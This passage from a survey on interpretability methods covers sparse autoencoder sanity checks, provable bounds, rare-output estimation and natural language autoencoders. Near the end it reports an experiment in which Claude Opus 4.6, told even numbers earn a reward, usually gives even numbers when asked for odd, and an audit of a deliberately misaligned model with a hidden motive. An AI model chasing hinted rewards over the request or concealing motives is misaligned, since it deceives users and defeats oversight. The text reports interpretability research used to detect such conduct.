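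The post proposes a test in which someone must tell five SAE latents from five invented directions with similar properties, using individual prompts but not the dataset. If the latents are the model's own units, the model should process them differently from the invented directions. But a latent that fails the test could still be informative. The Wikipedia latent, for example, might be a combination of features the model does have, such as brackets, numbers and a formal tone.

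### Recovering 3,200 known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features were known. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them, with varying strengths. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents (3,200) and the correct L0 (20), and counted a feature as recovered if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with that of some latent.

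When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of the three, BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents across a batch of inputs, found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, applies its limit to each input separately and recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

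A rough calculation shows how an SAE can explain so much variance with the wrong directions. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given vector typically has a cosine similarity with it of about a third. Subtracting the best multiple of that direction removes about a ninth of the vector's squared length. After 20 such steps, roughly (8/9)²⁰, or 10%, of the squared length remains. A random dictionary with a good enough encoder could therefore explain about 90% of the variance without containing any of the true features.

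The features in this data were independent, unlike those in a real network. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true directions. With 20 active latents, its average best cosine similarity was 0.64, compared with 0.31–0.44 for the other designs.

### Freezing the dictionary at random

Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real language models. They kept the trained network and randomized part of the SAE, whereas Heap and colleagues had randomized the network but not the SAE. One control fixed the decoder, which contains the latents' directions, at random values, and another did the same with the encoder's weights. A third, "soft-frozen" control let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more.

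They compared the SAEs on two tasks besides reconstruction. In the probing task, a classifier had to detect a concept, such as positive sentiment, from the single most informative latent. In the editing task, the researchers transferred latent values from one city to another, so that the model would place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

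| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In the headline results, the controls scored close to trained SAEs on probing (0.69 against 0.72), editing (0.73 against 0.72) and the accuracy of verbal descriptions (0.87 against 0.90). But the probing and editing figures come from different controls, and neither did well on both tasks. Across two models, three layers and two SAE designs, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

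The editing score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is barely better than that. In the other two layers tested, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.53, trained or not, so comparisons in those layers could hardly have shown a difference.

The soft-frozen control did best at editing, but it is far from random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. If r is the random starting direction and f is a feature perpendicular to it, the latent can end up pointing along

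0.8r + 0.6f,

which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder can also train freely, so it could learn to detect the feature accurately. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random starting direction has practically no chance of being within 37 degrees of a given feature. This rules out a latent that matches the feature exactly, but not one that partly represents it.

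They also tried stricter limits. At a minimum similarity of 0.95, a latent can reach a similarity of only about 0.31 with a perpendicular feature. The editing score fell to 0.68 and probing accuracy to 0.64. These results are harder to attribute to learned directions, although the encoder was still learning. The frozen decoder also had some advantage, because its random directions came from a distribution with the same covariance as the model's activations.

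The probing result is more damaging for SAEs. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, so good probing accuracy is weak evidence that training found the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate SAEs, not rejecting SAEs themselves. They recommend training all three controls alongside any new design and comparing them on each measure separately.

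### Tasks on which random dictionaries do worse

Trained dictionaries do outperform random ones on some tasks. Shi and colleagues cite a test by Makelov and colleagues on the circuit for the John and Mary task. When researchers tried to control the model's answer by changing only a few latents, an SAE with a frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained dictionaries.

*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used SAE latents to match corresponding items, such as terms in different languages. It compared a trained SAE with a random dictionary of the same width and sparsity, using a success criterion set in advance. The trained SAE was significantly better in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied in the other. The random dictionary also did worse than the model's ordinary activations. However, the random dictionary had a random encoder, which makes it an easier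 control to beat than one with a frozen decoder and a trained encoder.

Other measures fail even simpler checks. *Targeted probe perturbation* measures whether removing a concept's latents disrupts a classifier for that concept without affecting other classifiers. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) found that this score and a related one fell during training when calculated with 500 latents, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained SAEs for images with an untrained SAE and with random activations. Only a few of the scores it examined clearly distinguished the trained SAEs from these controls.

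A control should also match the real latents in properties unrelated to meaning. For example, a latent that fires on one token in a thousand may differ from a random direction only because it is rarely active. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) compared latents with random directions and with controls matched to each latent's firing rate. It also selected latents on one set of text and tested them on another, so that latents that did well by chance during selection would not count as successes.

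### Agreement between random starts

Another check is to retrain an SAE from a different random start. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize their average similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each on Pythia 160M shared 42% of them, and two with about 131,000 each on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even among nine SAEs trained on the same Pythia layer, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the others.

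Many of the latents without a partner were still readable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description was 87% accurate. Readability therefore doesn't guarantee that another training run would find the same latent. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

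In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the latents in an SAE were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the others, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Removing unstable latents did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable latents to allow for how rarely those fired.

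The individual unstable latents varied from run to run, but together they covered similar subspaces. To investigate why, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data with 80 features in unrelated directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run. The latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions describe a plane about equally well. An unstable latent may therefore belong to a part of the activation space that the model uses, even if its direction is arbitrary.

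They also repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, although descriptions of the latents could still score highly. Seed stability therefore distinguishes the trained network from the random one, which description scores fail to do. This result also complicates the idea that random networks just preserve a fixed set of sparse directions from the text, because if they did, different SAEs should have found the same directions.

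Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, but Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, could largely predict from a single SAE which latents were stable. Their classifier used six simple statistics and ranked a stable latent above an unstable one 87% of the time. The best single predictor was how close a latent's direction was to its ten nearest neighbors. Crowded latents were more stable than isolated ones, the opposite of what they had expected. To check whether dense packing alone explained this, they compared each dictionary with a randomly rotated copy of another, and the prediction fell to chance.

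Stability depends heavily on the settings. In the same experiments, on a 512-dimensional layer of Pythia 70M, 64% of latents were stable with 64 active at a time, but only 3% with 256 active. ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty are much more stable than TopK ones, though for GPT-2 they explained less of the variance at similar sparsity.

Agreement between runs, like agreement between methods, cannot reveal an error that they all share, such as absorption. When a latent recurs across runs, this is better evidence that it does not come from the random initialization than that the model uses it.

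### Training on the model's own text

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, suspected that SAEs are unstable partly because their training text is unfamiliar to the model. They trained SAEs on text that each model generated from only a start-of-text token, usually about 100 million tokens in total. For Pythia 2.8B, two such SAEs shared 29% of their latents. SAEs trained on three datasets of instructions and answers, which this model had not been trained to handle, shared 13–22%.

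Training SAEs on a model's own text did not improve on training them on ordinary web text. In four of five other models, SAEs trained on the model's own text shared fewer latents than those trained on either of two web collections. In the fifth, the number shared fell between those for the two collections. For Llama 3.1 8B, SAEs shared only 9–11% of their latents with any of the three training sets. Cho and colleagues suggest that the generated text was not varied enough. For example, the first words of the passages covered only a small part of most models' vocabularies.

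Other results favored training SAEs on the model's own text. These SAEs had fewer "fake features", defined as latents active on more than 10% of randomly generated tokens, in five of seven models, and they did best in 12 of 18 probing comparisons. But having fewer fake features does not show that the remaining latents are faithful. The model's own text also has common and rare topics, so an SAE trained on it can still have latents for whatever is common.

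### Networks with known parts

*Sparse Transformer* tests interpretability tools on a five-layer language model, trained on simple children's stories, whose computation is partly known. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight most active for each token, so its output is exactly a sum of eight known vectors. Descriptions of the model's neurons were 87% accurate, compared with 61% for an ordinary model with the same loss.

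The researchers then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, giving each the correct number of units and the correct sparsity. For each neuron's output vector, they found the closest direction in each dictionary. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE. The transcoder also did better at other sparsity levels and in other designs.

This is good evidence that information about a layer's input helps to recover the layer's parts. However, the test favored transcoders, because this transcoder had the same form as the layer it imitated and could in principle have copied it exactly. It still fell well short of a perfect match, even though its squared error was only about 1% of the output's variance. Also, the eight active neurons are a known answer only about the layer's structure, and if several neurons always work together, the model's own unit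 could be the group.

Artificial data with a known hierarchy can test whether an SAE finds structure in the data. Such data could come from the random hierarchy model or from Brill's percolation model, in which random links between points create clusters of very different sizes. But a network trained on the data may skip a level of the hierarchy or represent two levels together, so scoring an SAE against the hierarchy alone would reward it for finding structure that the network may not use.

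### How far results from toys transfer

Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with frozen parts scored about as well on Gemma as a trained TopK SAE, and concluded that TopK's success on artificial data did not carry over. This is weak evidence, because they used the same measures that they think can't show whether an SAE has found the right features. The trained SAE could have recovered many more of Gemma's features without scoring much higher.

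Seed stability is a more indirect comparison. Two SAEs that each recovered 99.9% of the same features would share nearly all their latents, but Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs trained on language models with different seeds shared 30–42%. So the toy with equally common features must differ from language models in some important way. For instance, they may have far more features than the SAEs have latents, or features that do not correspond to single directions.

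Failures on artificial data can also be misleading. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only make recovery harder, but their artificial data had 20 active features per 100 dimensions. The SAEs for Gemma in the table had 160 active latents in 2,304 dimensions, or about 7 per 100. If Gemma has about that many active features, its activations are less crowded than the artificial data, which would make its features easier to separate.

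The sparse transformer is closer to an ordinary language model because it processes real sentences, but its MLPs are limited to eight active neurons, unlike ordinary ones. The team that built it also trained a dense layer to imitate one of its sparse layers, and found that each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse neurons. Researchers could test their tools on the dense layer, using the sparse neurons as an answer key. They would first have to check that the dense layer computes with the same parts as the sparse layer, because it was trained only to produce the same output.

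## Bounding the effect of discarded detail

Most of the tests described so far measure how well an explanation works on a sample of inputs. A bound would guarantee that the parts a coarse description leaves out can change a chosen observable by no more than a stated amount. Greenspan and colleagues want interpretability tools to come with such guarantees, because a sample can miss the rare failures that matter for safety.

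### Separation of scales

Such a bound requires separation of scales. Let c be the coarse description of a network's state, f the detail it leaves out, and X the observable. The strong form of the claim is that

|X(c, f) − X(c, f′)| ≤ ε

for all values f and f′ that the detail could take. Even a rare, potentially catastrophic change in the detail could then move X by at most ε. Greenspan and colleagues consider a weaker, probabilistic version more achievable. One way to write it is that, given c, changes larger than ε have a probability of at most p.

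In the earlier example of a model that predicts words from names, the description "scientist" meets the strong condition for "equation" with an ε of 2 percentage points. The description "artist" would need an ε of 19 percentage points to meet it for "canvas".

With several levels of description, Greenspan and colleagues want each level to be conditionally independent of the finer detail below it. This means that once the coarse variables are known, the finer ones add no information about the observable:

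P(X | c, f) = P(X | c).

If a model treated all physicists alike, learning that a physicist was Einstein would not improve a prediction of the model's output. In practice, the output would be only approximately independent of the discarded detail, and the errors could add up across levels. If each of ten levels lost one percentage point of accuracy, the coarsest description could lose ten points.

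Conditional independence does not by itself establish the strong claim. Suppose two features always occur together, and the description keeps the first and discards the second. The second then adds no information. But if the network uses only the second, changing that feature alone will change the output, and an unusual input might do that.

Nobody has shown that separation of scales holds for a large language model. Greenspan and colleagues propose it as a goal and expect to establish it first in toy models, under restricted conditions. Physicists can prove it for many idealized systems, but some valid ways of coarse-graining a system lack this property.

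### The average case and the worst case

Suppose a description discards 1,000 parts, each of which can shift an output by at most 0.001. If each part shifts it by the full amount in a random direction, independently of the others, the total is typically about

√1,000 × 0.001 ≈ 0.03.

In the worst case, all the shifts point the same way and total 1, which is ten times an error budget of 0.1. Independent shifts would exceed that budget only about 0.16% of the time.

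The favorable figure depends heavily on the assumption that the shifts are independent. If every pair of shifts had a correlation of 0.01, the typical total would rise to about 0.10, and the total would exceed the budget roughly a third of the time. A researcher could easily overlook such a small correlation between two parts. The correlations might also be absent from ordinary text and appear only on inputs designed to cause trouble.

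A worst-case bound avoids this assumption but may be too loose to use. The worst case can be much worse than the typical case. The decomposition of a four-layer language model's weights, for example, was much more accurate under random masks than under adversarial ones.

### Dangerously irrelevant details

Adding up the sizes of the discarded parts works only if small parts have small effects. Dangerously irrelevant details violate this condition. In the earlier example, a quantity m settles wherever −m² + um⁴ is lowest, which is at

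m = 1/√(2u).

With u = 0.01, the second term is half as large as the first at the value where m settles. It is only 1% as large when m is 1, so a researcher studying small values of m might reasonably drop it.

As u approaches zero, m grows without limit, but an error estimate proportional to u would approach zero. Perturbing u slightly would not show the problem either, since raising u from 0.01 to 0.0101 changes m by only 0.5%. A small singular value can also matter if its inputs are large, but a researcher could discover that by measuring its contribution on typical inputs.

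Greenspan and colleagues explain that, in renormalization terms, such a detail may be irrelevant near the large-scale theory of interest but relevant near a neighboring one. Setting it to zero can change which large-scale theory repeated coarse-graining leads to. To detect a detail like the earlier component that discourages repetition, a researcher would have to remove it and generate whole texts.

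### Compact proofs

The first measured bounds based on mechanistic explanations came from very small networks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%. Running a model on all 17 million possible inputs proves its accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but a good explanation should make a shorter proof possible.

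A compact proof combines a general theorem with a calculation. The theorem is that a certain calculation on a model's weights never overestimates the model's accuracy, so performing it on a particular model gives a lower bound on that model's accuracy. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in this calculation.

They found that the models pay about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next smaller one, and copy the number they attend to. Attention produces a weighted average, so its worst cases occur at the extremes. A proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. If the model is right on all the simple inputs related to a more varied input, it is also right on the varied input. Even shorter proofs calculate the worst case separately for each pathway through the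 model.

| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| check simple inputs only | 34 million | 95.3% |
| treat pathways separately, with an averaging trick | 2 million | 70.2% |
| the same, without the trick | 2 million | 34.9% |

The averaging trick keeps a bound from combining worst cases that cannot occur together. Suppose y is either 0 or 10, one pathway contributes y, and another contributes −y, give or take 0.1. The total is never below −0.1. Adding the pathways' separate minimums gives 0 − 10.1 = −10.1, because the minimums occur at different values of y. Moving the second pathway's average for each y into the first pathway before taking the minimums cancels the two large terms, so the bound becomes −0.1.

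Gross and colleagues compare a proof to a "pessimal ablation", in which an experimenter sets the unexplained parts of the model to the values that do the most damage. The gap between the model's true accuracy and the proven bound reflects the damage that the proof cannot rule out.

They found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding, since they left fewer aspects of the model unexplained. More faithful explanations also gave tighter bounds. For example, some proofs replaced the table of attention scores with its largest rank-one component. Among proofs of the same type, the bound was higher for models where that component was more dominant, which made the replacement more accurate. In the clearest case, this dominance accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds.

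A loose bound may reflect a clumsy proof rather than a poor explanation. The averaging trick, for example, doubled the proven accuracy while leaving about the same number of dimensions unexplained. Comparing explanations of the same network is more informative. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) did this for small networks trained on group operations (rules for combining two elements, such as performing one rotation after another). Its explanation gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs than earlier explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a general way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

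The main obstacle to handling larger models is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. The table of attention scores is a product of four matrices. Approximating the whole table with one component caused little error. But approximating each matrix separately, and assuming the errors combined in the worst possible way, gave an error bound orders of magnitude too large, which made the proven accuracy worthless. The errors do not combine that badly, but there may be no short explanation of why.

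### Bounds for dictionaries and circuits

Gross and colleagues had to design their proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to build one from a crosscoder, a dictionary whose latents reconstruct the activations of several layers at once. If εₗ is the error bound after layer l, the proof calculates

εₗ = Kₗεₗ₋₁ + δₗ,

where Kₗ is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and δₗ bounds the new error that the dictionary adds at that layer. If every layer adds 0.01 and magnifies nothing, the bound after 12 layers is 0.12. If every layer could triple a difference, it would be about 2,657.

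Part of the new error comes from interactions between latents. The proof treats each neuron as if it responded only to its strongest latent, so the other latents' contributions count as error. In a 33-million-parameter language model trained on children's stories, the strongest latent supplied on average only 30% of a neuron's total latent input. A training penalty on the other latents raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. With this penalty, keeping only the strongest latent at each neuron of one layer preserved 63% of the performance recovered by the full reconstruction, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. The resulting bounds are informative for a single MLP layer, but those for the whole model are still too loose to guarantee anything.

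In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) obtained stronger guarantees for circuits in small image classifiers. They used a neural network verifier, a program that can prove a statement about every input in a continuous region. They gave it the full network and a copy that computed only the circuit. In the copy, the discarded parts could take any activations that the full network produces on images within a chosen region. The verifier had to prove that the two outputs never differed by more than a set tolerance.

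This comes close to the strong form of separation of scales, for one circuit and a limited range of disturbances. Hadad and colleagues also applied the test to circuits found by the usual method of setting discarded parts to zero:

| Image collection | Ordinary circuits that passed | Size of ordinary circuits | Size of certified circuits | Time to find a certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 46% | 65.1 | 65.6 | 90 minutes |
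| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 58% | 20.0 | 17.0 | 12 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 38% | 32.6 | 34.3 | 48 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 57% | 5.8 | 5.4 | 3 minutes |

Sizes are average numbers of neurons for MNIST and of image filters for the others. The certified circuits were about as small as the ordinary ones. However, finding an ordinary circuit took less than a second, and verification still takes too much computation for state-of-the-art models. The guarantees also cover only regions around particular images.

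A search that removes one part at a time can stop too early when parts cancel each other. Hadad and colleagues also proved that this cannot happen if the circuit has to work both for every input in a region and for every permitted setting of the discarded parts, provided that those settings cover the same region and can be combined freely.

### Estimating rare outputs

A guarantee that allows rare exceptions is useful only if someone can estimate how rare they are. A set of 65,536 random samples has only about a 6% chance of including a one-in-a-million event. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) looked for methods that work better than random sampling, using transformers with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction on randomly generated inputs. The true probabilities, which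 they obtained from about four billion samples, ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only about 65,536 times.

One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects for the search having made those inputs more likely. If the token appears on 10% of the selected inputs, and each of those is 100,000 times less likely under the original distribution than under the search, the estimate is 0.1/100,000, or one in a million. Another approach splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated pieces and combines every first piece with every second piece. This turns 65,536 activations into about four billion artificial ones, but it assumes the pieces are independent. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did better of the two.

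Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that can estimate the probability of an output without finding an input that produces it. Suppose a model computes a cryptographic hash, which scrambles its input into one of 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs. Finding an input that gives a particular output is infeasible, but treating the hash's output as random gives a good estimate of that output's probability.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied the same transformers in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Importance sampling often estimated a probability of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had corrected such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in a real application. Recombining activations avoided zeros but gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

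Parulekar and Liu's own method moves activations toward the rare output in stages. For example, six stages with a 10% chance of success each would give a probability of one in a million. The method was less biased than recombination, though its errors varied more from token to token. It did about as well or better when overestimates and underestimates counted the same, but recombination did better when underestimates were penalized heavily. The staged method relies on an approximate model of how activations are distributed, so its estimates are not guaranteed upper bounds.

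*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that calculates averages, correlations and higher-order statistics of the activations from one layer to the next, without sampling. In networks with four hidden layers and 256 neurons per layer, the method used about as much computation as 5,700 samples, and its error was below 30% for events with a probability of about two in a million. It could help with structureless errors because it calculates how noise typically combines instead of assuming the worst case.

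Its guarantees, however, apply only to wide networks with random weights. Training selects weights for their combined effect, so treating them as independent noise may no longer work. The Alignment Research Center, which produced both this work and Wu and Hilton's, has also published a collection of tiny trained networks. The Center writes in *AlgZoo* that matching the accuracy of sampling by analyzing the weights would be a major breakthrough for most of the larger ones, including one with only 432 parameters.

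For large language models, researchers can at least perturb the supposedly irrelevant directions and check how much the observable changes, as Greenspan and colleagues suggest. If the change stayed within the error budget for all of 3,000 randomly chosen perturbations, researchers could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 such perturbations would exceed the budget. This would not apply to perturbations chosen by an adversary.

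## Human concepts and the model's own units

People find a decomposition easier to understand when they can name its parts. But training only pushes a network to reduce its loss, so the parts it computes with may not match any human concept. A tool that favors parts with familiar names could therefore describe the network less faithfully.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, borrow a distinction from philosophy between the vehicle of a representation and its content. The vehicle is the thing inside the network that carries the information, such as a direction in activation space, and the content is what it represents, such as dogs. A researcher can find a real vehicle but misdescribe its content, or name a content that the model does represent but attach it to the wrong vehicle. The second mistake happens, for example, when a latent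 for words starting with "S" does not activate on "short".

### How standard scores favor familiar concepts

Automated labeling mostly tests descriptions of latents. In a common version, a language model called a simulator reads a latent's description and predicts the latent's activity on each token of a text, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Even a latent that the model depends on will score badly if no short phrase describes when it fires. Researchers who choose between tools by average score will therefore tend to choose tools whose latents match categories people already have.

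Concept probing has a similar bias. It starts from a list of human concepts and finds the latents that best predict each one, so containing other concepts doesn't raise a dictionary's score.

Even a good match between a unit and a human concept can mislead. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, give the example of the "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI reported in 2017, a single unit whose activity correlated reasonably well with the sentiment of labeled sentences. They prefer to call its concept "sentiment_M", with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs systematically from human sentiment.

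Human concepts are sometimes a good guide to what a network represents. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be accurately predicted from AlphaZero's activations. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game, so it can't have picked these concepts up by imitating people. The result does not establish that it uses all of them.

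### Chess concepts without names

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched the same program for concepts that people lack. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. They compared its activations z⁺ along the continuation it preferred with its activations z⁻ along worse ones, and looked for the sparsest vector v that satisfies

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

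at every step. Such a vector measures something that the preferred continuation has more of. Reversing the inequality finds something that AlphaZero avoids. Neither calculation uses human labels.

The researchers then filtered the vectors. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the vectors. To test for novelty, they checked whether activations from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct a vector better than activations from human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest, so about 175 of every 10,000 candidates would survive both filters.

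The surviving concepts are hard to name. In one position, most players would continue an attack on the king with a rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. The published version of the study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), roughly describes the concept as piece maneuvers that span the board, but adds that such labels oversimplify the concepts.

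Four top grandmasters tried to learn some of these concepts from examples. They solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Judging by the percentages, each test had 12 or 16 puzzles, so together the grandmasters improved from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. This suggests that people can learn at least some of the concepts without names for them. But the grandmasters may have improved because they picked up AlphaZero's general style, or because the later puzzles were easier. Schut and colleagues addressed the first possibility for the earlier version of AlphaZero, which improved more after training on a concept's own positions than on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They did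 not make this comparison for the grandmasters.

Adding a concept vector to AlphaZero's activations also improved its play on puzzles that matched the concept, but that experiment used strategic themes that people had already labeled. The study is therefore stronger evidence that AlphaZero's activations contain teachable patterns without ready names than that AlphaZero computes with the particular vectors found for them. The teachability filter also leaves out any concept that AlphaZero uses but a student network can't learn from examples.

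### New words for a model's concepts

Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing words for such concepts. Words that survive in a language tend to be general enough to reuse but specific enough to be informative, and they want the new words to be both as well. As a demonstration, they trained vectors for new words while leaving a language model's weights unchanged. One word stood for the model's own notion of a good response, and using it in prompts helped them see which kinds of responses the model rated highly.

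One objection is that people could describe any concept by combining enough existing words. Hewitt and colleagues agree that this may be possible, but compare it to having to explain what a house is instead of saying "house". Without the short word, people could not easily form new ones such as "houseboat".

Using a new word for a unit may stop researchers from assuming that it matches a human concept, but doesn't make the unit more faithful to the network's computation. The latent d₄ in the earlier example would still correspond to nothing in the network if it were renamed.

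### Counting the reader's effort

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, combine the two demands in a single measure. They score an explanation by its description length, the number of bits needed to write it down, and split this into two costs:

L = L_rep + L_int.

The representation cost, L_rep, covers the parts of the decomposition and their connections, while the interpretation cost, L_int, covers explaining those parts to a particular reader. A grandmaster would probably need less explanation of an AlphaZero concept than a beginner would, although the decomposition would be the same for both.

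Replacing one decomposition with a more compact one improves the explanation only if L_rep falls by more than L_int rises. Suppose a new decomposition saves 500 bits of structure. If a grandmaster needs 100 extra bits to understand its unfamiliar parts, the explanation improves by 400 bits for the grandmaster, but if a beginner needs 700 extra bits, it gets 200 bits worse for the beginner.

The explanation of each part must also be faithful, meaning that a reader can use it to reconstruct what the part does, to within a chosen error. This prevents a familiar but inaccurate description from being preferred just because it is short.

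The split is useful, but the structural cost is less objective than it first appears, because someone has to choose the code used to measure it. Gauderis and colleagues suggest a code that gives shorter descriptions to structures they expect people to find easier to interpret, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. They prove that compression improves the explanation if the code ranks decompositions in the same order as their interpretation costs. This condition is demanding, and they avoid measuring L_int directly because that would require human judgments. Their hope that such codes exist for real models depends on explanatory optimism, the conjecture that people can understand most of the important behavior of an intelligent system.

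### Models that explain activations in words

A language model could also translate between the model's units and human language. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained several models to answer three kinds of questions about Llama 3.1 8B: which inputs activate a given direction, how its output changes when an experimenter swaps some of its activations, and how its answer changes when part of the prompt is missing.

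For the questions about directions, the training answers were automated labels for SAE latents. A model trained on these labels can inherit their bias toward describable units. Its descriptions scored slightly higher with a simulator than the labels it was trained on (about 45 against 43, where 100 is a perfect correlation), but this doesn't show that Llama computes with those latents. For the other two kinds of questions, the answers came from experiments on Llama, so accuracy on them is better evidence of faithfulness.

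Li and colleagues found that a model generally explains itself better than other models explain it. When describing whole activations from Llama 3.1 8B, the model itself scored 50, compared with 21 for Qwen 3 8B and at most 34 for the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. But the closely related Llama 3 8B scored 49, so the advantage seems to come largely from having activations similar to those being explained.

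Natural language autoencoders need no such labels, because one copy of the model only has to describe an activation well enough for another copy to rebuild it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, note that accurate reconstruction doesn't require the description to be readable or true. They kept the descriptions readable by first training both copies on summaries written by Claude, which was told to imagine what a language model would need to consider to predict the next token. Without this initial training, some early runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The categories in the descriptions therefore come partly from Claude's guesses about language models, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

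A good reconstruction shows that the description contains enough information for the reconstructor to rebuild much of the activation. But the reconstructor is built from the model's own early layers, so it can produce a similar activation by processing original text quoted in the description, even if the description doesn't explain what the activation represents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some quoting, but the descriptions, at under 500 tokens, were too short to copy the original texts in full.

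Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also tested whether the descriptions contained a hidden code. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in their ordinary meaning. The descriptions still contained many false details. One description of a passage about Korean history named a historical source that the passage did not mention. On average, deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The paper warns that claims about the model's reasoning could be wrong in the same way and would be harder to check.

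Interventions provide stronger evidence. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number but included a hint in the prompt that even numbers would earn a reward. The model usually gave an even number. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation, rebuilt the activation from both versions of the description, and added the difference to the original activation. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change, which is good evidence that the description captured something that influenced the answer. A similar edit to the planned rhyme in a poem succeeded only about half the time.

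The descriptions from natural language autoencoders can be useful without being fully reliable. Anthropic tested whether AI agents could discover the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model without seeing its training data. Agents with the autoencoders succeeded 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools.

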